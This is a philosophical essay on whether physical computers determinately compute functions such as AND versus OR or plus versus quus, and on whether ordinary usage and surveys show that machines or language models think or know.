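Computers are made of gates, small circuits that take in one or more voltages and put out another. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate with two inputs. Each voltage is either low (0.2 to 0.7 volts) or high (1.0 to 1.5 volts), and the output is high only when both inputs are high. To treat the gate as doing logic, we have to decide which voltage means 1, or true, and which means 0, or false.

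| Voltages | High means 1: AND | High means 0: OR |
|---|---|---|
| low, low → low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high → low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low → low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high → high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

In the middle column, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. In the right-hand column, the output is 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Both columns describe the same four physical events. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example around 1950.

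Some functions don't have this problem. A gate that turns high into low and low into high computes NOT, and it still computes NOT if we swap the labels. Fresco and colleagues call such functions self-dual, and show that they are rare. Among all the functions that take n inputs of 0 or 1 and give one output, the proportion that are self-dual is

2^(2^(n−1)) / 2^(2^n).

Of the 16 functions with two binary inputs and one output, 4 stay the same when we swap the labels on the voltages. With five inputs, only one function in 65,536 does. Engineers don't choose functions at random, so these figures don't measure how many real circuits are affected, but they show that making a circuit larger doesn't by itself prevent the problem. Suppose a circuit adds four-digit binary numbers and drops any carry past the fourth digit. If we swap the labels on all its voltages, the same circuit computes x + y +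 1, so it gives 6 for 2 and 3.

We can also get two functions from one circuit without swapping any labels. Fresco and colleagues adapt an example of Shagrir's in which a circuit has low, middle and high voltages. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and in the middle range otherwise. The circuit computes AND if we count only high voltages as 1, and OR if we count middle voltages as 1 too. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir call this functional indeterminacy, because it comes from how we group the physical states. They use "interpretative indeterminacy" for cases where we keep the same grouping but change what the states stand for.

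People make use of interpretative indeterminacy. A slide rule adds lengths, but its makers mark it with a logarithmic scale so that people can use it to multiply. In a similar example from Papayannopoulos and colleagues, a device that adds 1 and 2 to get 3 also multiplies 2 by 4 to get 8, if we read each number n as 2^n.

To avoid this problem, Dewhurst proposes in *Individuation Without Representation* that we identify a computation by its physical properties, such as voltages. The gate then does only one thing, whatever we call it. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and one that runs on water would then compute different functions, as would two electrical gates that worked at different voltages. This is a serious drawback, because engineers describe gates as computing AND so that they can ignore such differences.

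### A program in base 10 and base 13

The philosopher Michael Rescorla uses a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which is the largest number that divides both exactly. The method is Euclid's. *Computational Implementation* (2016) quotes the computer scientist Donald Knuth's version of it, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Divide m by n and call the remainder r.
2. If r is 0, stop. The answer is n.
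3. Otherwise, put n in place of m and r in place of n, and go back to step 1.

Someone types "115" and "20". Dividing 115 by 20 leaves a remainder of 15, dividing 20 by 15 leaves 5, and dividing 15 by 5 leaves 0, so the machine prints "5".

A community that counts in base 13, where the places in a numeral stand for ones, thirteens and 169s, would read "115" as 169 + 13 + 5, or 187 in our notation, and "20" as 26. Dividing 187 by 26 leaves 5, dividing 26 by 5 leaves 1, and dividing 5 by 1 leaves nothing, so the greatest common divisor is 1. If the machine prints "5", it gives this community a wrong answer. Inputs such as "20" and "10" wouldn't reveal the problem, because the machine prints "10", which is right in both bases.

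Rescorla concludes that only the machine that uses base 10 is running the program for finding greatest common divisors, even if the other machine has the same physical workings. *Against Structuralist Theories of Computational Implementation* (2013) uses such cases to argue that what a machine computes sometimes depends on what its symbols mean as well as on its causal organization.

Rapaport disagrees, using a point from his colleague Stuart Shapiro. The programming language Common Lisp has separate settings for the base in which it reads numerals and the base in which it prints them. If both are set to 13, the machine converts "115" into its internal code for 187, and the same program correctly prints "1". So a machine that worked properly for people who use base 13 would differ physically from ours.

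This is a good reply if the question is how to build a machine for the base-13 community. But suppose a factory there makes a machine and mistakenly leaves it set to base 10. Is it a base-13 machine that makes mistakes, or a base-10 machine in the wrong place? By Cummins's test, which asks whether some interpretation makes all the answers right, it works perfectly in base 10, even though the factory would have to refund its customers.

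Rescorla (2007) points out in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability* that a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, works on marks, so we have to decide which numbers the marks stand for before we can say which function of numbers it computes. Suppose a machine doubles a row of strokes. If n strokes stand for n, it computes 2n. Some textbooks use n + 1 strokes for n, so that even zero has a stroke, and then the machine computes 2n + 1. Others use the extra stroke only for inputs, and then it computes 2n + 2.

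### Plus and quus

The American philosopher Saul Kripke invented a function called "quus", which he defined like this:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Suppose you have never added a number as high as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", a function that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, you should have answered 5. Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. Remembering that you thought "I mean plus" doesn't help, because the sceptic will ask what you meant by "plus" then. If you have added larger numbers, the sceptic can choose a limit higher than any of them.

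Kripke also applied the problem to machines, mainly in unpublished lectures. The philosopher Edward Feser summarizes the argument from an article by Jeff Buechner. Suppose a machine has given the right sum for every pair of numbers entered so far, but shows 5 when someone types 68 and 57. It could be an adding machine that has broken down or a quus machine that is working correctly. To call the 5 a malfunction, we must already know which program the machine is supposed to be running, which is what we are trying to find out.

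Kripke argues that we can't show the machine is an adding machine by saying it would have shown 125 if it hadn't malfunctioned, because calling the result a malfunction already assumes that it was an adding machine. Feser says that asking the programmer would only confirm that nothing in the machine itself settles whether it is one.

Several of Feser's readers objected that we could tell which question a machine answers by looking at its wiring. A quus machine needs some part that checks whether either number is 57 or more, and an ordinary adding circuit has no such part. They are right that we don't have to guess from past answers, because an engineer who has never seen the machine add 68 and 57 can still predict from the wiring that it will show 125.

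But the engineer's prediction assumes that nothing breaks, and what counts as breaking may depend on what the thing is for. One reader gave the example of a fuse, which is meant to melt, whereas a lamp has failed if its wire melts. Another difficulty is that no real machine can add all numbers. A pocket calculator may show "Error" for any total above a certain size. We say that it adds but has a limited range, though we could also say that it perfectly computes a function whose value for large numbers is "Error".

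A machine's wiring settles what it will do under given conditions, but it is less clear whether the wiring settles what the machine ought to do. *Miscomputing Individualistically* defends the view that, given the laws of nature, a machine's physical structure fixes what it computes. The paper also argues that this view easily explains how a machine can make mistakes, while views that appeal to the machine's surroundings have trouble explaining this. Kripke would deny that the explanation is easy, because he thinks a physical structure contains no standard for its own correct working.

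### Which facts could settle it

Three gaps separate a machine's workings from a user's question. When a calculator shows 42, we can ask which function it computed, what its numbers stand for, and which question the result answers. The table shows how much four kinds of fact help to close each gap.

| Kind of fact | Which function? | What do the numbers stand for? | Which question? |
|---|---|---|---|
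| Causal structure | Rules out most functions, but not AND or OR for the gate | Doesn't separate metres from dollars | Doesn't settle it |
| What the machine would do with other inputs | Separates plus from quus if nothing breaks, but not AND from OR | Doesn't separate metres from dollars | Doesn't settle it |
| Design history | Settles it if the designer's intention counts | Can settle it for a machine with one subject, such as a taxi meter | Gives only the usual question |
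| Surroundings | Can help, through what the machine is connected to | May settle it, on some theories of content | Settles it only by including the user |

The AND and OR readings of the gate predict the same voltages in every case, so no experiment on the gate could favour one of them. Plus and quus give different results for 68 and 57, so we can test a machine for the difference. This makes quus the easier case, at least if we only want to know what a machine will do.

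An engineer's drawing might label a component an "AND gate". Fresco and colleagues cite Dennett's view that, in a designed machine, the designer's choices determine which physical changes count as input and which as interference. A brain has no designer, and Kripke argues, as Feser reports it, that natural selection can't fill that role, because for any program evolution might have given us, there is another with the same survival value. For example, plus and quus would have been equally useful to an ancestor who never had to count 57 of anything.

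In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir considers a gate's surroundings by connecting it to a robot arm with two touch sensors. We can adapt his example to the gate in the table of voltages. In one version, a sensor sends a high voltage when touched and the arm moves when the gate's output is high, so both sensors must be touched for the arm to move. In the other, a sensor sends a low voltage when touched and the arm moves when the output is low, so touching either sensor is enough. We would naturally use AND to explain the first arm and OR to explain the second, though the gate is the same in both. Shagrir thinks the difference is in what the voltages represent.

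Egan denies this. In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she argues that the relevant facts outside the gate are ordinary causal facts about how the device responds to voltages, and that once we have stated them, nothing is left for representation to settle.

Egan is right that we can explain when each arm moves without mentioning representation. But we can also describe the second arm as staying still if nothing touches the left sensor and nothing touches the right one, which is AND again. The causal facts determine when the arm moves, but not whether moving counts as 1 or 0. Shagrir similarly says that the indeterminacy can extend to the whole system.

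As Papayannopoulos and colleagues explain, Gualtiero Piccinini thinks that what a device computes can depend on how it interacts with its immediate surroundings. Others think it depends on what the device does for an animal in its environment, or on what scientists want to explain. Chalmers accepts that one system can perform more than one computation and doesn't consider this a problem. His may be the simplest answer, but it means we can't say that a gate is answering a question about AND rather than OR.

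Biologists face the same problem. Locusts have a nerve cell that helps them escape from approaching objects. According to Fresco and colleagues, we can describe part of this cell either as adding or as multiplying by adding logarithms. To choose between these descriptions, researchers have to look beyond that part, for example at neighbouring structures.

Even if everyone agreed on the function, the numbers could stand for different things. Jerry Fodor, developing a suggestion by Georges Rey, imagined two computers whose internal workings are identical at every step, though one simulates the Six Day War and the other plays chess. Rapaport mentions a real method for analysing X-ray data that, with a few modifications, also solves Sudoku puzzles. Several theories of content allow that a machine's history or its connections with the world might determine what its symbols stand for, but we could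 not tell from a description of its internal steps whether a given symbol stood for a knight or a tank.

We can know what the numbers stand for and still not know which question someone is asking. Suppose a strip of wall is 115 centimetres long and 20 centimetres high, and two people run Rescorla's program on these measurements. One wants to know the largest square tile that will cover the strip without cutting. The other has already bought 5-centimetre tiles and wants to know whether they will fit. The program computes the same function for both people, the numbers stand for the same lengths, and both learn what they need from the "5" on the screen. If we count the two people among the machine's surroundings, then the surroundings determine the question, but only because the people know what they want to find out.

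### Ross's argument that machines don't add

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, draws a much bolder conclusion from cases like quus. He argues that human thinking can't be an entirely physical process. His argument is about formal thinking, which means thinking with a definite logical or mathematical form, such as squaring a number. Feser (2013), in *Can machines beg the question?*, sets it out roughly like this:

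1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.
4. Machines are purely physical.
5. So machines don't do formal thinking.
6. People do formal thinking.
7. So people aren't purely physical.

A process is determinate in Ross's sense if it has one form and not some other, incompatible form. This is a separate matter from whether earlier events fix later ones. Ross thinks that when you square 7, you are squaring, and not carrying out some other operation that happens to give 49. A machine's physical states always fit other functions as well, and watching it for longer won't rule them all out.

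One of Feser's readers thought that people's mistakes in arithmetic were a problem for the first premise. If someone usually thinks that 1 + 2 is 3 but occasionally thinks it is 4, why say that they are adding? Other readers replied that the 4 is a mistake only because the person was trying to add. This seems right about people, but we would also call it a mistake if an adding machine with a loose wire gave 4. Defenders of Ross reply that the machine's 4 is a mistake only because its makers and users wanted it to add.

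The physicist Robert Oerter objects that whatever Ross uses to show that a computer can't carry out the pure function of addition is also true of a person, such as an imagined woman called Hilda who can add. By the same reasoning, Hilda can't add either, which contradicts Ross's claim that people can.

Feser replies that Oerter begs the question. To show that Hilda doesn't add, Oerter has to assume that she is purely physical, which is just what he and Ross disagree about. Ross makes the same assumption about the computer, but both sides accept it there. Feser denies that Ross begs the question in the opposite direction. Ross assumes that Hilda does formal thinking and infers, rather than assumes, that she is more than physical.

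Feser is right about the logic. The argument is valid, so if Oerter can't assume that Hilda is purely physical, he has to argue for it independently or reject one of Ross's premises. According to Feser, Oerter first read the second premise as a claim about what we can know. On this reading, a machine could be computing just one function even if we can't tell which. This might work for plus and quus, where there are facts about the wiring that past answers don't reveal. It doesn't work for the gate, because we already know everything relevant about its voltages.

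Richard Wein rejects the first premise instead. In a guest post on Oerter's blog, Wein (2013) argues that Ross hardly explains the "pure forms" he thinks logical thinking must involve, and that we have no good reason to believe we need them. Ross defends the premise by arguing that we can't coherently deny that our thinking is determinate, presumably because the denial would itself rely on reasoning. But a critic can accept that people reason well without accepting that their reasoning excludes every alternative function in the way Ross requires.

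Feser has to show that no physical process is determinate and that people do formal thinking in a sense that requires determinacy. Kripke's sceptic supports the first claim by showing that a machine's answers fit both plus and quus. But the sceptic began with people, arguing that everything Hilda has said, done or consciously told herself also fits both functions. If evidence of this kind is too weak to show that a machine adds, Feser has to explain what better evidence Hilda has that she does.

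Feser replies that the words and images that pass through Hilda's mind are as material as her behaviour, so we should expect them to be indeterminate too, but that her grasp of the concept of addition is immaterial. If her grasp is immaterial, that would explain why the sceptic's examples don't apply to it, but not what makes it a grasp of plus rather than quus.

If Ross is right, a calculator doesn't know that it is multiplying, because on its own it isn't multiplying. If Oerter is right that Hilda is in the same position, indeterminacy doesn't distinguish her from the calculator. She may still know which sum she is doing when the calculator doesn't, but the reason would have to be something else.

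### When two tasks reduce to each other

*The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y*, an online essay, proposes that if two tasks reduce to each other, it is meaningless to ask which of them a machine is "really doing". One task reduces to another if we can take any machine that does the second and, with little extra work, connect something to it that gets the first done as well.

AND and OR are a good example. If we add an inverter, which computes NOT, to each input and to the output of an AND gate, we get an OR gate, because

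x OR y = NOT (NOT x AND NOT y).

The same three additions turn an OR gate into an AND gate, so by this criterion it doesn't matter which function the original gate computes.

The essay defends the criterion by appealing to what we ordinarily mean. When we say that a calculator adds, we mean that someone who wanted to add could use it to do so. When we say that a phone finds the shortest route to the pub, we mean that someone can easily get the route from what it displays. The phone itself only changes some pixels. Inside it, a string of ones and zeros might represent a number, a word or a date, and nothing about the physical state makes one of these readings more correct than the others. The essay argues that saying the phone multiplies tables of numbers already goes beyond its physical state, so we have no good reason to refuse to say that it finds the route.

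A commenter objected that two tasks rarely reduce to each other exactly. If the reduction is only partial, the two descriptions may agree in ordinary cases but differ in unusual ones. The commenter's example is Godot, a program for making video games. It is better described as imitating the appearance of light than as simulating light. Its scenes usually look right, but it takes shortcuts that don't correspond to anything light does, so anyone who relied on it to predict how a room full of mirrors and coloured glass would look could be badly wrong.

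The author replied that every description has limits. We say that a desktop computer multiplies, even though it wouldn't multiply inside the sun. But people are unlikely to use a computer there, whereas they do put mirrors in video games. When a machine takes part in decisions, the unusual cases may be the ones we care about most.

The criterion also has a problem when the reductions are exact. Suppose we have a quus machine and want to add 68 and 57. We can give it one column of digits at a time, since every digit is less than 57. It returns 15 for 8 and 7, so we write 5 and carry 1. It returns 11 for 6 and 5, and the carried 1 makes 12, so the total is 125. We can also make a quus machine from an adding machine by attaching a part that checks for numbers of 57 or more. So each task reduces to the other with little extra work. But if someone types 68 and 57, the adding machine shows 125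 and the quus machine shows 5, and it would be strange to call that difference meaningless.

The criterion may therefore work best when the two descriptions agree about every possible run of the machine, as they do for the gate. It would then also apply to the floor and the shop. There may be nothing in the calculator that settles whether it is really working out an area or a bill.

Asking what a machine knows can still be meaningful. Another commenter pointed out that we sometimes care about what we can learn from an output about a machine's insides. A programmer can make a computer print a scream when someone presses a button, but this doesn't show that the computer is in pain. The criterion concerns only what people can use a machine to do.

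### Does an algorithm include its purpose?

The algorithm that a machine runs might settle which question the machine answers. If Robin Hill is right that an algorithm must include its goal, anyone who specifies the algorithm has also specified what it is for.

The way mathematicians describe algorithms gives this some support. Rapaport quotes the logician Stephen Kleene, who described an algorithm as a method for answering any question from an infinite class. Dean, in *Algorithms and the Mathematical Foundations of Computer Science*, similarly calls an algorithm a procedure for achieving a particular mathematical end. For Euclid's algorithm, the end is to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the class contains questions such as "What is the greatest common divisor of 115 and 20?" but none about tiles.

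People on the other side point out that something can carry out a procedure without having any idea of its purpose. Rapaport takes an example from the science writer Brian Hayes about ants that collect their dead in one place. We could give the ants' algorithm as "To create an ant graveyard, gather all your dead in one place." We could also give it as two rules:

- If you see a dead ant and aren't carrying one, pick it up.
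- If you see a dead ant and are carrying one, put yours down near it.

An ant needs only the second version. The first helps us understand what the ants are doing, but an ant would have to plan and organize to follow it.

The two sides also disagree about when an algorithm has failed. The philosopher Carol Cleland imagines a hollandaise recipe that works on Earth but produces a mess on the Moon, where the egg and oil don't combine. If the purpose of making hollandaise is part of the recipe, the recipe fails on the Moon. If the recipe is only a series of steps, the cook has followed it correctly and made something else. The two sides count algorithms differently too. Fodor's chess and war programs are two algorithms if an algorithm includes its purpose, and one if it doesn't.

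Rapaport suggests that part of the disagreement comes from treating two questions as one. "Which machine is this?" has a single answer, which we find in its instructions. "What does this machine do?" has one answer that describes how it rearranges symbols, and another for every way of interpreting them. Piccinini's comparison with a loom illustrates the same distinction. A loom set up to weave the pattern of the American flag will weave that pattern in whatever threads someone loads, even purple and plum, so whether the result is a flag depends on the person who loads it as well as on the loom's settings.

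Rapaport also separates the function a procedure computes from the reason for computing it. This allows a compromise in which Euclid's algorithm has a narrow question of its own, "find the greatest common divisor", but the tiler has to supply "find the largest tile". The compromise fits Kleene and Dean well, and it explains why the same algorithm appears in mathematics books and in programs for tilers.

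Even if Hill is right that a complete statement of the algorithm must say what it is for, a machine can run the algorithm without containing that part of the statement. Programmers often put the purpose in a comment at the top of a program, such as "Finds the largest square tile for a wall." Before the program runs, a compiler usually translates it into machine instructions, leaving out the comments.

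## What ordinary use of "know" and "think" can show

A programmer may know that the compiler has left out every comment about walls and tiles, and still say that the program "thinks" the wall is 20 centimetres high. People often talk about machines this way. According to the argument from conventional usage, competent speakers' use of "know" and "think" shows whether the words are true of computers. Hauser relied on this argument when he said that calculators calculate because we all talk as if they do. Other philosophers have argued in the same way that machines can't think.

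### Wittgenstein and Hacker on what we say

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein remarked that we say only of human beings, and of what is like them, that they think. In the *Blue Book*, which he dictated in the 1930s, he compared the question "Could a machine think?" with a similar one about whether a machine could liquefy a gas. Someone who asked the second question a century earlier wanted to know whether anybody could build such a machine. Wittgenstein thought the question about thinking troubles us for a different reason. Livengood and Sytsma, in *Empirical Investigations*, quote him as saying that "A machine thinks" seems "somehow nonsensical", as though we had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. On this view, we can answer the question without examining a computer.

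The British philosopher and Wittgenstein scholar Peter Hacker develops the remark in *Men, minds and machines* (1990). He holds that a wide range of expressions apply literally, or primarily, only to human beings and to creatures that behave like them. The word "mind", for example, mainly concerns the intellect and the will, as when someone sorely tempted to resign is said to have half a mind to do it. Hacker knows that AI researchers say their machines see, recognize and decide, but he puts quotation marks around "beat" when he writes about chess programs and masters, and around "calculate" when he writes about computers. He says that a machine does have purposes, but that they are the ones its designers gave it.

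We can set out the argument against machines like this:

1. Competent speakers apply "think" and "know" literally only to human beings and to what behaves like them.
2. The way competent speakers literally apply a word settles what it can be true of.
3. Computers don't behave like human beings in the ways that matter.
4. So it isn't literally true that computers think or know.

A lot depends on what counts as behaving like a human being. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* holds that our concept of a thinking being is tied first to human appearance and then to coherent replies. A pocket calculator has neither, but a chatbot can converse coherently for hours, so the third premise was much easier to accept in 1990 than it is now. Hacker could reply that talking like a person isn't enough, because a thinking creature must also want things and be able to feel tempted. But when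 everything that talked also ate, slept and got bored, ordinary speakers had no need to decide which similarities mattered most, so their past usage may not cover a machine that has only some of them.

### Turing's prediction

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing refused to argue from usage. He wrote that if we looked for the meaning of "machine" and "think" in how people commonly use the words, we would end up using a Gallup poll to decide whether machines can think, which he called absurd. He asked instead whether a machine could pass what we now call the Turing test.

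Livengood and Sytsma point out that Turing had attended Wittgenstein's lectures in 1939, and they read Turing's remark about polls as a jab at Wittgenstein. They also argue that if Turing's new question is too different from the old one, he has only changed the subject, and that we can't judge how different it is without knowing what "think" ordinarily means. *Can Machines Think?*, an early reply to Turing, observes that he calls the study of normal usage absurd and then substitutes his own definition.

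In the same paper, Turing predicted that by the end of the century word usage and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He didn't offer this as proof that machines think, but it is a problem for anyone who argues as Hacker does. If usage in 1950 showed that machines couldn't think, it seems that a later change in usage could show that they can.

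The best reply is that a word can change its meaning. The word "computer" once referred to people and now refers to machines, but nobody concluded that those people had been machines. If "think" changed similarly, someone who said in 1950 that machines can't think and someone who says now that they can might both be right, because they would mean different things by "think". A change in usage would be evidence about machines only if people kept the word's old meaning and learned that it applied to more things than they had realized.

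Turing had a reason to expect people to learn this. He thought that those who denied that machines could think were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything else. If he was right, usage in 1950 partly reflected people's experience of simple machines. "A machine thinks" would then have sounded absurd for much the same reason that "a machine flies" once did, rather than because thinking is the wrong kind of property for a machine, as colour is for a number.

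### Is it a decision about words?

Some writers think that usage can't support either side because there is no fact for it to reveal. In a remark on the quotation website Quotewise, the linguist Noam Chomsky says that asking whether a computer is playing chess or translating Chinese is like asking whether aeroplanes can fly. He adds that we could ask the same about people, since an Olympic long jumper's "flight" is only about ten times shorter than the best chicken's. He calls these "questions of decision, not fact", in which we decide whether to extend a word by metaphor. The blog post *Chomsky's misreading of Turing* (2013) traces the point to his book *Powers and Prospects*, where he credits it to Turing. The post disputes a different claim of Chomsky's, that Turing found the whole subject of thinking machines uninteresting.

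The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a similar comparison when he said that whether a computer can think is no more interesting than whether a submarine can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, which is a fact about English usage, not about how either machine moves.

Nintil's *All aboard the Turing Submarine* replies that the answer depends on what we mean by swimming. If it means moving through water by moving parts of one's body, then it is a fact about submarines that they don't swim, even though people decided what the word means. Likewise, we can use "know" so loosely that the shopkeeper's calculator knows it is working out a bill, but its circuits will still do exactly what they did when its owner was measuring a floor.

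The philosopher Henry Shevlin takes the comparison further in *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026). He calls a concept deep if it depends on a thing's internal workings, and shallow if it doesn't. "Swim" is fairly deep because it requires certain kinds of movement, whereas "fly" is shallow enough to cover birds, helicopters and rockets. Mental imagery is deep too. Some people who report having no mental images can still work out accurately how an object would look if it were rotated, and we say that they do this without imagery rather than with a different kind of imagery. Shevlin suggests that belief and desire are shallower than mental imagery, so they might apply to a machine whose insides are very unlike a brain.

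He largely agrees with Dijkstra that such facts about words do little to help someone who wants to know what a system can do. But people also care about the words. A user who asks whether a chatbot companion understands them may not be satisfied with a technical report on its design.

### Asking people directly

Livengood and Sytsma ran something close to Turing's poll. They recruited native English speakers aged 16 or over through a website and asked one group whether a machine could think, another whether a computer could, and a third whether a robot could. Seventeen of 65 people (26%) said yes for a machine, 27 of 75 (36%) for a computer, and 27 of 56 (48%) for a robot. Only the difference between the machine and the robot was statistically significant.

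Almost everyone agreed that computers are machines, and everyone in the third group agreed that robots are. Anyone who thinks that robots are machines and that a robot could think should also accept that a machine could think. So the replies seem to depend partly on which word the question uses. Livengood and Sytsma suggest that people are more used to hearing about intelligence in connection with computers and robots than with machines in general.

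Some participants said that a machine can't think because it has no brain, while others said that a computer can think because it has one. The more religious participants were much less likely to say that a machine could think. Only 2 of the 29 said so, compared with 15 of the other 36.

The samples were small, and the study seems to date from several years before ChatGPT. But it suggests that Turing's prediction hadn't come true on time, because someone who told these participants that a machine could think could have expected about three in four of them to disagree.

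In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) put a similar question to specialists. Of the 105 who responded, about half were philosophers and over a third were computer scientists. Some in each group gave no definite answer or found the question unclear.

| Question | Philosophers: yes | Philosophers: no | Computer scientists: yes | Computer scientists: no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do language models know things now? | 11% | 54% | 34% | 31% |
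| Could they in theory? | 24% | 33% | 55% | 21% |

The answers about "now" concern the models of 2024, so better models might have changed some of them. The answers about theory are less likely to be out of date. Most people in both groups agreed that something that isn't human can know things, so few can have thought that "know" applies only to people.

Part of the disagreement may be about the word "know". When Fierro and colleagues asked about definitions of knowledge, 52% of the computer scientists agreed that it is true belief, while 49% of the philosophers disagreed. In one experiment, the language model Llama-3 said that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs, and that mammals don't lay eggs. Under a strict version of the true-belief definition, which requires a believer's other beliefs to be consistent with the one in question, it didn't know that platypuses are mammals. Under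 a definition that requires justified true belief, it did know, because it gave good reasons when the researchers asked it to explain its answer step by step. Two people using different definitions could therefore agree about everything Llama-3 did and still give opposite answers to the survey.

### Counting the words

People's answers to a survey may differ from the way they ordinarily talk. Aune, Mackiewicz and colleagues (2025) searched about 20 billion words of news writing and found "knows" paired with "ChatGPT" only 32 times. News From The States reports that the researchers had expected journalists to write about AI as if it were human much of the time. When they read the examples in context, even a verb such as "learns" didn't always imply that the technology was like a person.

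Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language in the Reporting*, seem to have found the reverse. Three students read about 600 abstracts from a 2022 conference on language technology and 49 news articles about AI from the BBC, the *New York Times* and the *Register*. They decided whether each sentence that made a claim described AI in human terms, and an academic reviewed their decisions. They counted "The model learnt the class labels" as ambiguous, because an expert would take it as a metaphor but a newcomer might not, and "The model understands" and "The model knows" as explicit.

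| | Research abstracts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with ambiguous human terms | 19.8% | 17.2% |
| Claims with explicit human terms | 2.9% | 7.3% |
| Texts with at least one claim of either kind | 64.0% | 87.8% |
| Texts with at least one explicit claim | 12.6% | 46.9% |

The paper's summary gives 74% for the abstracts and 88% for the news articles, but its detailed counts for the abstracts come to 64%.

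These results conflict much less than they seem to. Shardlow and colleagues counted a whole article if it contained a single claim in human terms, so even fairly rare phrases could produce a high percentage. The abstracts had about 6 claims each and the news articles about 15. Suppose that a quarter of all claims used human terms and that writers scattered them at random. The chance that a text contained at least one would be

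1 − 0.75^6 = 82% for an abstract,

1 − 0.75^15 = 99% for a news article.

The real figures are lower because some writers use many such phrases and others use none. But the calculation shows that the news articles could have a higher total mainly because they were longer. In single claims, the two kinds of text were nearly the same, except that journalists used more explicit terms.

The two teams also counted different things. Most of the claims that Shardlow and colleagues marked contained ambiguous words such as "learnt", which Aune's team often judged harmless in context. One of their examples of human terms is a news sentence saying that "the system lied", which a search for "ChatGPT" followed by "knows" would miss. Finally, most of the 20 billion words have nothing to do with AI. Thirty-two is a small number, but we can't tell how often journalists were willing to say that ChatGPT knew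 something without knowing how often they mentioned it.

Shardlow and colleagues also trained a program to score nearly 45,000 abstracts written between 1991 and 2023, and found that human terms became more common at every conference they examined. But the program predicted human judgements only roughly, and the field had moved from linguistics towards machine learning, where words like "learn" are standard technical terms. Cheng and colleagues' *AnthroScore* (2024) also found a rise in research papers, and more human terms in news headlines than in the papers the headlines reported on. Their method estimates whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of a system's name. But when Shardlow and colleagues tried it on their own texts, its scores matched their annotators' judgements poorly.

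A rise in such words would fit Turing's prediction only if writers meant them literally. Counting the words can't show whether they did, because someone who writes that a model "struggles" with long sentences may just mean that it makes more mistakes with them.

### Do the words influence readers?

People may describe machines in human terms because other people do. If so, the usage could spread without anyone learning more about machines, which would make it weaker evidence. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* warns that even saying a system "ignored" something implies that it could have paid attention.

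In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording affects readers. They recruited 900 people in the United States and used the responses of the 815 who passed a reading test. Most participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest things to buy or watch. Each text had two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading.

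Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes, including whom people would hold responsible for harm, whether they thought humans might lose control of AI, and whether they expected it to replace doctors and teachers. For 12 outcomes, the combined results for both technologies favoured the conclusion that the human terms made little or no difference. The result for the remaining outcome, how AI would compare with human teachers, was inconclusive. A separate group of 97 people took a clearly more negative view of AI's effect on society after reading articles about its dangers, so a single reading session could change people's minds.

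The researchers also asked participants to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot, to see whether they would adopt human terms. Those who had read about language models in human terms showed no sign of using more of them than those who had read the plain version. This is some evidence against the idea that such talk spreads simply because people copy it, though reading a few pages in one sitting is very different from hearing it for years. The experiment didn't ask participants whether AI knows or thinks anything.

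*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) did ask about mental capacities, and the results differed. People's attributions changed when the researchers presented language models as companions. This presentation described what the system was for, which may influence people more than the choice of a verb. But an advertisement can present a chatbot as a friend without changing how the chatbot works. If this is enough to change what people say about its mind, what they say is weaker evidence about the chatbot.

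### From what people say to what is true

Even if most people said that chatbots know things, they could be speaking figuratively, as when a driver says that the car doesn't want to start. They could also be speaking loosely. Fierro and colleagues note that researchers have often said that a model knows a fact if it correctly fills in the gap in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __", even though it might give a different city when someone rephrases the sentence. Or people could mean it literally and be wrong.

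It is hard to tell which of these a speaker is doing. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) discusses proposals that people who call chatbots conscious may be speaking figuratively, sincerely or from a state between make-believe and belief. Shevlin suggests asking whether speakers would stand by their words on reflection. How much they would risk for those words is also a clue. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious and sought a lawyer to represent it. He plainly meant it, but few if any experts agreed.

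Livengood and Sytsma explain when usage could settle whether machines can think. If everyone used "think" only for things with souls, and "machine" only for things without them, it would follow from the meanings of the words that no machine thinks. But if people called something a thinker when it could represent its surroundings, draw conclusions, choose between actions and learn from failure, we would learn from usage only what to look for, and somebody would still have to find out whether a machine could do those things. The explanations given by Livengood and Sytsma's participants suggest that speakers use "think" in different ways, so usage may give no single answer.

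Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, defend a more modest argument from usage to truth. They accept that everyone who attributes mental states to language models could be mistaken. But they think the practice gives us some reason to accept certain attributions until we find a better reason to reject them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. People readily attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models.
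2. This is evidence about what our concepts of these states cover, and a theory that departs from it needs a good reason.
3. Plausible accounts of these states ask for little. On one of them, a belief is an internal state that represents something and has the right effects on what the system does.
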